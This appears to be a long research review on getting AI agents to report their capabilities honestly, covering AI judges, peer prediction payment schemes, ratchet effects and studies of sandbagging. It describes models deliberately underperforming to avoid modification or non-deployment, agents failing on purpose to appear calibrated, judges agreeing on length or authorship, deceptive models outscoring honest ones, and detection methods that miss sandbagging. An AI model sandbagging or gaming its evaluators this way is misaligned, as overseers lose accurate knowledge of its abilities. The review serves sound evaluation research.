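Expert grading is expensive, so many platforms have a second AI model judge the work. A proper scoring rule then rewards the agent for reporting its probability of passing the judge, which may differ from its probability of success. Suppose the agent believes it has a 0.62 probability of success, and the judge passes 85% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. The agent's best report is 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.565. If the judge passes only 40% of successful attempts, the best report falls to 0.286, and an agent that honestly reports 0.62 appears to be exaggerating greatly.

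AI judges can miss most of an agent's successes on long tasks. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded agents working on websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes on the shortest third of the agents' runs, but only 18% to 48% on the longest third. A judge's error rate on one kind of work may therefore not hold on another, though the analysis doesn't show that length alone caused the drop.

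A common way to correct for the judge's errors is to measure its error rates once and apply them to every agent. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this method left errors of up to 0.245 in the estimated success rates and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Adding random human checks reduced the largest average error to below 0.003. With these checks, the judge grades everything, people regrade a random sample, and the estimate includes the average correction, weighted by the sampling probability. The result is right on average even if the judge is badly wrong, because the checks don't depend on the judge's accuracy.

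The same correction works for payments. Suppose the agent reports 0.71, fails, and persuades the judge that it succeeded. It gets a score of 0.916 when it should have earned 0.496. If people check 10% of tasks, the platform pays 0.916 for an unchecked task. For a checked task, it subtracts ten times the difference between the two scores, leaving −3.28. The average payment is 0.9 × 0.916 − 0.1 × 3.28 = 0.496, so the agent gains nothing by fooling the judge. This holds only if the agent can't also fool the people or predict which tasks they will check.

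## Scoring reports against other models when results cannot be checked

Random human checks work only if somebody can tell whether a task succeeded, and sometimes that takes as much work as doing the task. If an agent reviews a large program and reports no security flaws, the only way to confirm this is to repeat the review. Peer prediction doesn't need a confirmed result, because it scores each reporter by how its answer relates to other reporters' answers.

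Rewarding reporters only for matching each other doesn't work. Suppose a model solves 90% of its tasks, and two judges that are each right 80% of the time report whether it solved a particular one. If one judge concludes that the model failed, there is still a 62% chance that the other will say "solved", so the first judge gets a higher expected reward by saying "solved" too.

### Treating an answer as a prediction

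*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) scores each answer by how well it predicts another rater's answer. Suppose two judges report whether a model solved a task. The model solves 60% of its tasks, each judge is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If one judge thinks the model solved the task, there is a 71% chance that the other says "solved". If the first judge thinks the model failed, the chance is 36%. The method therefore converts an answer of "solved" into a forecast of 0.71 and "failed" into 0.36, then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast once the other judge has answered.

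With a Brier score, a judge that thinks the model solved the task has an expected score of 0.796 if it reports "solved" and 0.673 if it reports "failed". A judge that thinks the model failed has an expected score of 0.769 if it reports "failed" and 0.646 if it reports "solved". Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no judge can raise its expected score by misreporting while the others report honestly.

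This guarantee has two weaknesses. The platform needs the 60% and 80% figures to calculate the forecasts, and honesty isn't the only equilibrium. If both judges always report "solved", each earns 0.918, compared with an average of 0.784 for honesty, and neither can gain by changing only its own answer.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removes the need for the platform to know the figures. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Suppose a large group of the same judges considers a task that the model solved. About 80% say "solved", but their average prediction is only 64%, because the judges that got it wrong expect fewer "solved" answers. If the model failed, 80% say "failed" and the average prediction is 57%. In both cases the correct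 answer is more common than predicted, so it scores well.

Under this scheme, a respondent maximises her expected score by answering truthfully, even if she believes she is in the minority. This holds if the other respondents are truthful, everyone starts from the same background beliefs, and there are very many respondents.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys of people that come close to capability self-reports. People reported which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from lists in which a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised those who claimed to recognise invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

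### Comparing agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several tasks to separate informed agreement from blind agreement. In its simplest form, the payment works as follows:

1. Two judges assess the same task, and each also assesses other tasks.
2. Each judge earns 1 if their answers on the shared task match.
3. The platform then takes one judge's answer on a second task and the other judge's answer on a third, and deducts 1 if those match.

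The judges don't know which tasks the platform will use for which step. In the example, honest judges agree on the same task with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Each says "solved" 56% of the time, so their answers on different tasks match with probability 0.56² + 0.44² = 0.507. An honest judge's average score is the difference between these probabilities, about 0.173.

| What the judges do | Match on the same task | Match across tasks | Expected payment |
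|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.68 | 0.507 | 0.173 |
| Both always say "solved" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, the other always says "solved" | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Both say "solved" if the answer is longer than the median | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that making a full effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any judge a higher payoff. The platform doesn't need to know how accurate the judges are, and it needs only a few reports on each task. But the method assumes that there are just two possible answers, that a judge making an effort is right at least half the time, and that the true result is the only feature of a task that judges can base their answers on. The strategy in the table's last row violates the third assumption.

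The two-answer limit matters for capability self-reports, which often use several levels of confidence. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with graders who score essays from 1 to 5. A grader who thinks an essay deserves a 2 knows that her peer may well give it a 1. If both graders report 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2, they match more often and earn more, but the platform can no longer distinguish the two grades. Agents that report high, medium or low confidence could merge neighbouring levels in the same way.

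The correlated agreement method counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Grades of 1 and 2 then count as a match, so the graders gain nothing by reporting both as the same grade. No pair of strategies scores higher than honesty, and any strategy that ignores the task scores strictly lower. The platform has to know which answers tend to go together, or estimate this from reports on many tasks.

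Shnayder and colleagues checked 104 grading questions from online courses, with 325,523 assessments in total. The condition that makes simple matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Correlated agreement works for all of them. However, according to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), it is guaranteed to make honesty strictly better than every alternative only if no two answers tend to occur with exactly the same set of peer answers. If "high" and "medium" confidence both tend to occur with the same peer reports, an agent can swap one for the other without lowering its score.

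### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Judges that report whether an answer is long score almost three times as high as honest ones. Reporting length is also an equilibrium, because a judge that reports honestly while its peer reports length scores zero. Its reports match the peer's no more often on the same task than on different ones.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no payment rule based only on the reports can guarantee that judges earn the most by reporting quality rather than an irrelevant feature such as length, unless the platform knows how the honest answers are distributed. If a rule pays at least as much for agreement on length as for agreement on quality, judges can do as well or better by reporting length. If it pays more for agreement on quality, the same rule pays more for agreement on length in another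 setting where the two features' statistical patterns are swapped. When judging quality also takes effort, there are settings in which every judge is strictly worse off being honest.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which students grade essays. Each student sees an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its standard of writing 90% of the time and its length every time. Half of the essays are good on each measure. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment rule, students earn 0.08 for agreeing on quality, 0.32 for agreeing on writing and 0.50 for agreeing on length, which is the information the teacher wants least.

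Gao and colleagues recommend dropping peer prediction wherever a platform can get some trusted assessments. Instead, the platform would check a random share of the judgments against a trusted assessor and pay a fixed amount for the rest. They prove that using peer prediction for the unchecked judgments would require at least as many checks, under every peer prediction method they knew of that works without prior knowledge of the distribution.

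The two schemes can require very different amounts of checking. Suppose an honest judgment takes effort worth 0.01 to the judge, observing length takes none, and the trusted assessor is also right 80% of the time. If judges are paid only for checked judgments, an honest judge expects to earn 0.173 per check and a judge who reports length expects 0. Checking about 6% of the judgments is then enough to make honest judging worth the effort, whatever the other judges do. This scheme pays nothing for unchecked judgments, but in the combined scheme judges who all report length still earn 0.5 on every unchecked task, so honesty isn't the best-paying equilibrium until the platform checks at least 67%.

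Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. Gao and colleagues point to a peer-grading system that used their approach and worked well over three years in a large class. In their comparison, though, they count only the number of checks, not the rewards the platform pays.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that judges have no reason to switch to an irrelevant feature if the intended judgment earns more than any alternative could. The running example can't meet this condition, because even perfect judges would earn only 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, less than the 0.5 they would earn by judging length.

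Kong and Schoenebeck more practically suggest asking for the low-effort answers as well. A grader reports her own assessment and can also report what someone would conclude from a quick look at the length or grammar. The platform then pays for what her assessment adds beyond the low-effort answers. In the example with two judges, length has nothing to do with success. Once the platform knows the length, agreement on it would add nothing, while honest judgments would still agree more often than chance. This method requires experts to know what less careful judges would say. The platform also needs to know which information is more valuable, or learn it from a large number of tasks.

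*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to written reviews. It uses a language model to measure how much one review of a scientific paper helps predict another review of the same paper. One version of the method rewards only the help that the reviewed paper's abstract doesn't already provide. Scores fell when the researchers replaced human reviews with GPT-4's, and fell further with GPT-3.5's. For both models, the drop was larger in the version that allows for the abstract, which suggests that more of their reviews' score came from the abstract than was true of human reviews.

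### Tests with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a similar measure to tell whether models answer questions honestly. Each round has three roles. The source is the model under evaluation, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a third model that predicts the target's answer. The source's score is

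log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P is the probability the expert assigns. Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.02 on its own and 0.08 after reading the source's answer. The source earns ln(0.08 / 0.02) = 1.39. If its answer misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.01, it loses 0.69.

If all the models share the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when those beliefs differ, as long as the pool of models is large and varied enough.

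They tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. In the training experiment, they first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

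The other experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, direct ratings did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked with participants more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it usually did better as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out the answer alone, so a witness's honesty makes little difference to her. A weaker juror relies on the witness, so an honest witness helps her more and a dishonest one misleads her more.

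The size of the expert also matters when the scores are supposed to identify correct answers. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, where 0 means no relationship. Correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no result tend to be low, so comparing the methods is more informative than looking at the values themselves.

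| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer scores than right ones. A platform that has a judge about as capable as the participants should therefore use the judge's ratings directly. Peer prediction is more promising when the participants are much more capable than any trusted judge.

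Size doesn't explain all the results, however. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy got the higher score on 79% of questions when the expert had 360 million parameters, 44% when it had 3 billion and 74% when it was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The subject matters too. Average peer scores tracked average accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and in the wrong direction in general knowledge (−0.56).

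Most of the deceptive models had been told to deceive, and the scores had no effect on what they wrote. These experiments therefore test whether peer scores can detect dishonesty, while only the training experiment tests whether the scores make a model more honest.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, adjust the judges using rewards based on comparing their verdicts. One model answers a question, and three judges, each with about 7 billion parameters, say whether the answer is correct. An algorithm repeatedly shifts each judge's probabilities towards the verdicts that earn higher rewards, without retraining the underlying model. The majority verdict then determines which answer is accepted.

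| Question set | Best of four other methods | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The other methods also combined the three models by majority vote, so voting alone doesn't explain the gain. On GPQA, a set of very hard four-option questions, accuracy was still below the 25% expected from guessing. On ARC-Challenge, two judges rose from below 60% accuracy to 86%, while the strongest rose only from 83% to 85%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from weaker judges moving towards the strongest one's verdicts. The algorithm applied the payments directly, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond if it only learned about them.

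Under this method's assumptions, honesty is a judge's best strategy whatever the others do, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. The reward is based on a table of how often two judges give each pair of verdicts. In the running example, both say "solved" on 40% of tasks, both say "failed" on 28%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs on 16%. The table's determinant is 0.40 × 0.28 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0864. If a judge always gives the same verdict, the determinant is 0.

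But if both judges report length, the determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The payment multiplies the determinants from two batches of tasks, so judges who both report length earn about eight times as much as honest judges. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each judge has only one piece of information about a task.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The proof also assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify this by noting that the judges run separately. But two models that learned the same misconception from similar training data will make the same mistake even when they run separately.

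Peer payments rise when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose the two judges in the running example are copies that are right on the same 80% of tasks and wrong on the same 20%. Their answers always match, so each earns 1 − 0.507 = 0.493 under the payment of Dasgupta and Ghosh, compared with 0.173 when their mistakes were independent, even though they are no more accurate. A third judge that is right 95% of the time and makes independent mistakes would earn only 0.259 when paired with one of the copies, about half of what each copy earns when paired with the other.

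Copies of a model can share large errors. In the software tests described earlier, separate instances of the same model were heavily overconfident about finished code, so two of them could often agree and both be wrong.

Using judges from different developers reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Qiu and colleagues repeated their honesty tests with participants from different model families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The advantage of a wide size gap remained, so the method wasn't just rewarding answers that resembled those of an honest majority.

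The results were less reassuring when deceptive models could support each other. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deception scored higher than honesty when at least two participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results varied between subjects when three were. Qiu and colleagues offer no guarantee against collusion. A majority that shared a mistaken belief could have a similar effect without intending to deceive, because its members' answers would predict each other well.

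Judges may also favour their own output, or output from their own model family. Peer scoring can reinforce this bias, because judges can also agree on authorship. Suppose half the attempts come from the judges' own family, and both judges recognise its style. If they pass all those attempts and fail all the others, they score 0.5, as they did by reporting length. In the experiment by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, one of the three judges was the same model that wrote the answers, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it favoured its own answers.

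Hiding the author's name doesn't help if the judges can recognise the style. Lu and colleagues had a language model rephrase and summarise each review before scoring it, to remove differences in style and superficial content. A platform could do the same with agents' work, although a summary might also leave out details needed to judge whether the work is correct.

### From answers to capability self-reports

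The two main language-model studies scored answers to questions and verdicts on those answers. Neither collected models' estimates of how likely they were to succeed at a task. The survey about recognising brands and terms tested self-reports, but its subjects were people.

A capability self-report is harder to score this way because the peers need information about the reporter's ability. Suppose the earlier agent, which has a 0.9 chance of success on half of its tasks and 0.3 on the rest, reports which kind each task is. If a peer identifies the kind correctly 80% of the time, honesty earns the agent 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 under the two-answer payment, but only 0.05 if the peer is right 55% of the time. If the peer is guessing, the agent earns nothing, whatever it reports.

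An agent can even be paid less for an honest report because it knows itself better than its peers do. Suppose a coding task looks easy, but the agent knows that it handles a required library badly. If there is an 80% chance that its peer will call the task easy for it, the agent expects 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.30 for admitting the weakness and 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.30 for hiding it. Kong and Schoenebeck describe the same problem with a geography question. Someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa may still answer Florida because she expects most other people to.

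Their solution is to give larger rewards for expert information, but it requires at least one other reporter to have that information too. For a model's hidden weaknesses, that reporter is most likely another copy of the same model. But a copy may also share the original's mistakes and goals, so agreement from the peers with the most relevant knowledge is the weakest evidence of honesty.

Peer payments also can't show whether reported probabilities are too high. If every agent adds 0.10 to each probability it reports, each agent's reports still predict the others' just as well as before, so a method that rewards such predictions would pay them the same. The platform would need some graded tasks to detect the shift.

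All of these methods assume that the reporter cares only about the payment. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. An agent that wants to be selected also has an interest beyond the payment, and a rival acting as its peer may gain by calling it incapable.

A selection benefit distorts peer payments much as it distorts a proper score. Suppose an agent reports whether it solved a task, and an honest peer with the 80% accuracy from the running example gives its own verdict. The agent expects a larger payment for saying "solved" whenever it thinks its chance of having succeeded is above 0.60, the average success rate. If saying "solved" also brings a benefit of 0.05, that threshold falls to 0.558. Larger peer payments would narrow the gap between the two thresholds without closing it, as a heavier weight does for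 a proper score.

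## Models that gain by appearing less capable

An agent can understate its ability without a calibration audit detecting it, because it can fail on purpose to make its results match its report. Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.62 but reports 0.30. If it deliberately fails about half of the tasks it could have solved, it succeeds on 30% of all tasks and appears perfectly calibrated however many are graded. On a Brier score where higher is better, it also expects 0.79 for the false report, compared with 0.7644 for an honest report and a real attempt. If it reported 0.71 instead, it couldn't raise its success rate to match, so enough graded tasks would expose the exaggeration.

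Success on a task shows that a model can do it, at least if the answer hasn't leaked. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have lacked the ability, misread the prompt or failed on purpose. An evaluator can try to reward the model enough that it shows its full ability, or look for ability that the test scores don't reflect.

### Paying for an ambitious target

Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory managers. Under the old bonus system, a factory earned its bonus by meeting a target, so its manager gained by persuading the planners that it could produce very little. A reform that began in 1971 let each factory choose its own target and made the bonus depend on that choice. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), describes three stages:

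1. The planners suggest a target T₀ and a bonus B₀ for meeting it.
2. The factory chooses its own target T, which changes the planned bonus to B₀ + β(T − T₀).
3. The factory produces an amount X. If it beats its target, it gains a further α(X − T). If it falls short, it loses γ(T − X).

The scheme works only if α < β < γ. Soviet guidelines required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it. The table is for a factory that can make 100 units, with α = 0.7, β = 1, γ = 1.3, and a suggested target and bonus of 80 each.

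| Target the factory claims | Amount it makes | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 − 1.3 × 20 = 94 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

With these numbers, the bonus equals the output minus 0.3 for every unit by which the claim was wrong. The factory loses 6 if its claim is 20 units too low or too high, and 20 if it claims 80 and then makes only 80.

A manager who isn't sure how much the factory will make has to weigh two risks. Raising the target by one unit adds β to the planned bonus. If the factory still meets the target, it has one unit less of surplus and loses α, so it gains β − α overall. If it misses the target, its shortfall grows by one unit and costs it γ, so it loses γ − β overall. At the best target, the expected gain equals the expected loss. If P is the probability of meeting the target, then

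P(β − α) = (1 − P)(γ − β),

which gives

P = (γ − β) / (γ − α).

With α = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1.3, P is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the factory chooses a target it is equally likely to meet or miss. If the planners raised γ to 2, the factory would choose a more cautious target, with P at 0.77. Weitzman suggests setting β in proportion to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortage. A manager who dislikes risk will choose a lower target than the formula implies.

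A developer could use the same payment to ask a model how many of 100 tasks it will solve. If the model has a 0.62 chance on each task and the results are independent, it does best by claiming 62. Its expected bonus is then about 61, because the number it solves usually differs from its claim by a few tasks. The developer learns how many tasks the model expects to solve, but not which ones.

Unlike a score based only on accuracy, this payment doesn't reward deliberate failure. If the suggested target and the bonus are equal, claiming nothing and failing everything earns nothing. A factory that has met its target still gains 0.7 for each additional unit, so it has a reason to keep working.

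But the scheme assumes that the factory gains only from the bonus. If a low claim brings it other benefits worth more than 6, it will claim 80 and make 100. If it must also produce little to get those benefits, it will hold back when they are worth more than 20. Similarly, if a developer withholds any model that solves more than 50 of the 100 tasks, a model that could solve 62 can claim 50 and stop at 50. It loses about 11 points of bonus, so it gains overall if staying in use is worth more than that. Multiplying all three coefficients by 100 would raise the loss from sandbagging to about 1,100 points, but the developer would still need to know that staying in use is worth less than that to the model.

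Companies have used similar payments for sales staff. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) explains that a company that sets sales quotas from its salespeople's forecasts gives them a reason to forecast the lowest sales they can. In 1978, Gonik described a scheme at IBM's Brazilian operations that based pay on both forecast and actual sales, so that salespeople gained by forecasting accurately and working hard. Gonik reported that the scheme worked well.

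Chen compares Gonik's scheme with a menu of simpler contracts. For example, a salesperson might choose between a fixed 40 plus 0.20 per sale and a fixed 10 plus 0.60 per sale. The second contract pays more if sales exceed 75, so the choice shows whether the salesperson expects to sell more than that. In Chen's numerical comparison, the company earned more with the best menu than with the best version of Gonik's scheme, apparently because the menu could encourage different amounts of effort in good and bad markets. For an AI model, choosing from such a menu would be a coarse capability self-report. The menu has the same weakness as the Soviet bonus, because a model with enough to gain from looking weak will choose the contract meant for a weak one.

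### The ratchet effect

Planners also tended to base future targets on recent results. Managers whose factory did well could expect a harder target next time, so they had a reason to hold back even after planners had fixed the current one. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose the planners set next year's suggested target equal to this year's output and leave the suggested bonus at 80. If the factory makes 100 this year, it will earn only 80 for claiming and making 100 next year. If it holds back and makes 80 this year, it will earn 100 for the same claim and output next year. The 20 it loses this year is recovered next year, and if the lower target lasts for two years, the factory comes out 20 ahead.

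The Soviet reform reduced this problem by fixing the suggested targets and coefficients at the start of a five-year plan, so a good year couldn't lead to a harder target until the next plan. Weitzman thought the longer delay considerably weakened the ratchet effect but didn't remove it. The rules also contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, which would weaken the protection if planners used them often.

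A model faces a ratchet if a high score leads its developer to restrict it or train an ability out of it. The Soviet remedy is hard to copy here. A developer can promise not to give a model harder work for a year, but it can't sensibly promise to ignore evidence that the model is dangerous, since developers assess danger in order to act on the result.

### Evidence that models sandbag

The early experiments gave models an instruction or a reason to underperform. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under ordinary instructions. That year, Meinke and colleagues told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% on a test. Its score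 fell, and its written reasoning included a statement that it needed to underperform.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that models produce results like the first simply because they follow instructions. They compare research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers unknowingly prompted a chimpanzee to make the signs they hoped to see. They also criticise experiments that give a model two conflicting goals and treat its choice between them as evidence of a hidden motive. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better might waver in the same way, and that would not be cause for alarm.

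The objection applies less directly to the experiment by Meinke and colleagues, because nobody told the model to answer wrongly. The model had to connect its score with its deployment, and its deployment with its goal. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, which together come close to an instruction to answer wrongly. As with the payoff prompts discussed earlier, a useful control would reverse the incentive, so that a low score prevented deployment.

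These experiments show that models can lower their scores selectively. This matters even if no model ever does so unprompted, because a dishonest developer could instruct a model to do it before an outside evaluation. There is much less evidence on how often models sandbag without being told to. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, summarises a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI found models that sandbagged when prompted, but no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously.

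In late 2026, experimenters were still giving models the motive to underperform. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model is told in its instructions that its goal is to help as many users as possible, that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would get it modified, and that it should therefore covertly underperform. In a note before the question, it is also told that it has already answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to the removal of its ability to sabotage research. This is a simple ratchet, but it is open to Summerfield and colleagues' objection because the model is instructed to underperform.

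*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers induce to study it from sandbagging that emerges from a model's learned objectives. Nearly everything researchers know about detection comes from the first kind. Developers have also begun to consider the problem in their own assessments. For example, the chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on deliberate underperformance.

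### Scores below chance

Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice questions to detect faked memory loss and other faked impairments. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score about as well as someone guessing at random. Someone who scores far below that must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them.

How far below is far enough depends on the number of questions and options. If a test has n questions and a guesser has a chance c of getting each one right, the probability of s or fewer correct answers by guessing is

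Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to s,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions with two options each, avoids all 30 and guesses the rest. It gets about 35 right. A guesser does that badly with probability 0.0018, or about once in 570 tests, so the evaluator has strong evidence of sandbagging.

If the questions have ten options, the same strategy gives about 7 correct answers where a guesser would get 10. Guessing alone produces 7 or fewer about 21% of the time, so this result shows almost nothing. Two-option questions work much better, although many AI benchmarks use four or more options. No version of the test detects a model that answers just enough questions correctly to get a modest score above chance. Even among people who fake impairments, scores below chance are rare, and clinicians combine several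 tests.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The models answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to deliberately underperform, as if they were much weaker. Because there were twelve combinations of model and subject, Cacioli used a strict threshold of 29 or fewer correct answers out of 500 for each.

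None of the twelve scores was below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest was 15.6%, for Llama on law. Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction, giving the same answer as before on roughly 60% to 90% of questions. Llama did follow it, and its psychology score, for example, fell from 57.6% to 41.8%. But it lowered its score by favouring the middle of the list regardless of where the right answer was, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%.

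Two of the models that didn't score below chance when given a general instruction to underperform were able to do so when given a more precise one. When Cacioli told the models to pick the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi 3.0%. Llama stayed above 10%.

Llama's tendency to choose E and F could itself be a warning sign, but the benchmark's wrong answers might have been more plausible in those positions. To test this, Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), rotated the answers to 2,000 questions so that each option moved to a new letter. When told to do badly, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. Its accuracy under that instruction was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with 38.0% overall when it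 answered honestly.

The result is weaker for individual questions. Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of them, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation. The pattern is therefore clear across a whole test but doesn't show why the model gave any particular answer. The evidence also comes from one obedient model, and Cacioli doesn't know how often other unusual prompts would produce the same pattern in honest models. A more capable model might underperform without favouring any letter.

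### An auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested a wide range of detection methods in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless their input contained a secret password. The password let the researchers confirm that these two models had the hidden ability. The other team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. It could compare each of the five with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

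In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours, could not train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that they were "confident that the only model that should be deployed" was Cedar, which was sandbagging on many tests. In the second phase, they had 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They correctly identified Cedar as sandbagging and one other model as honest, but reversed their correct judgment of Oak, the other sandbagging model, which underperformed only on a set of computer-security challenges. They ended with two of the five correct, slightly worse than the average result of tossing a coin for each.

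| Method | The two sandbagging models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and some suspicious errors in Oak | Frequent |
| Changing the prompt | Raised Oak's security score by 8 points but raised Cedar's scores less than some honest models' | Frequent, and different prompts helped different honest models |
| Probes for deception | Pointed clearly to Cedar but didn't work on Oak | Some, from harmless habits and a poor comparison set |
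| Adding noise (after the game) | Raised some scores | Raised scores in the same models even when the password had unlocked them |
| Training on one example of the test | Recovered the hidden ability of both | Raised some honest models' scores by 10 points or more |
| Training on an example of another test | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak | Raised the trusted model's score by 10 points in one case |
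| Training the models not to refuse requests | Recovered nothing | None, since scores mostly fell |

The auditors' expectations caused some of the false alarms, since an auditor who overestimates a model's ability is likely to mistake weak results for sandbagging. One suspect was in effect a copy of the trusted comparison model but appeared to be larger, so the auditors expected it to perform better and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. In another case, an AI agent that read the answers treated an honest model's score of 49.9% as a possible sign that the model was aiming for 50%.

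The probes came closest to working in the first phase. The auditors trained them to distinguish a model's internal activity when it played an honest character from its activity when it played a dishonest one. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and later analysis confirmed that these scores fell when the password unlocked Cedar's ability. But the auditors had no good way to check what the probes were measuring, so they gave the probes little weight. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability* also finds consistent internal differences between honest and sandbagging conditions across several types of model. Those comparisons include a known honest condition, but an auditor usually doesn't know whether a model has ever been honest.

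Asking a model outright is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested ordinary models and models known to sandbag with eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. On three of the questions, Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, falsely admitted to sandbagging, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. In the auditing game, the sandbagging models gave incriminating answers no more often than the honest ones.

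The game was deliberately difficult. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and wrongly accused none of the three honest ones. The rules rewarded auditors for stating high certainty, so they probably exaggerated their confidence. Ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

### Adding noise

A model that fails on purpose needs some mechanism to produce the failure, as well as the ability it hides. In 2024, Tice and colleagues proposed disrupting this mechanism by adding random noise to the model's weights. Noise should make an honest model worse, so if a model improves, the noise may have damaged whatever was holding its performance down. The usual measure, the improvement ratio, is the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. A model that rises from 40% to 50%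 has a ratio of 1.25.

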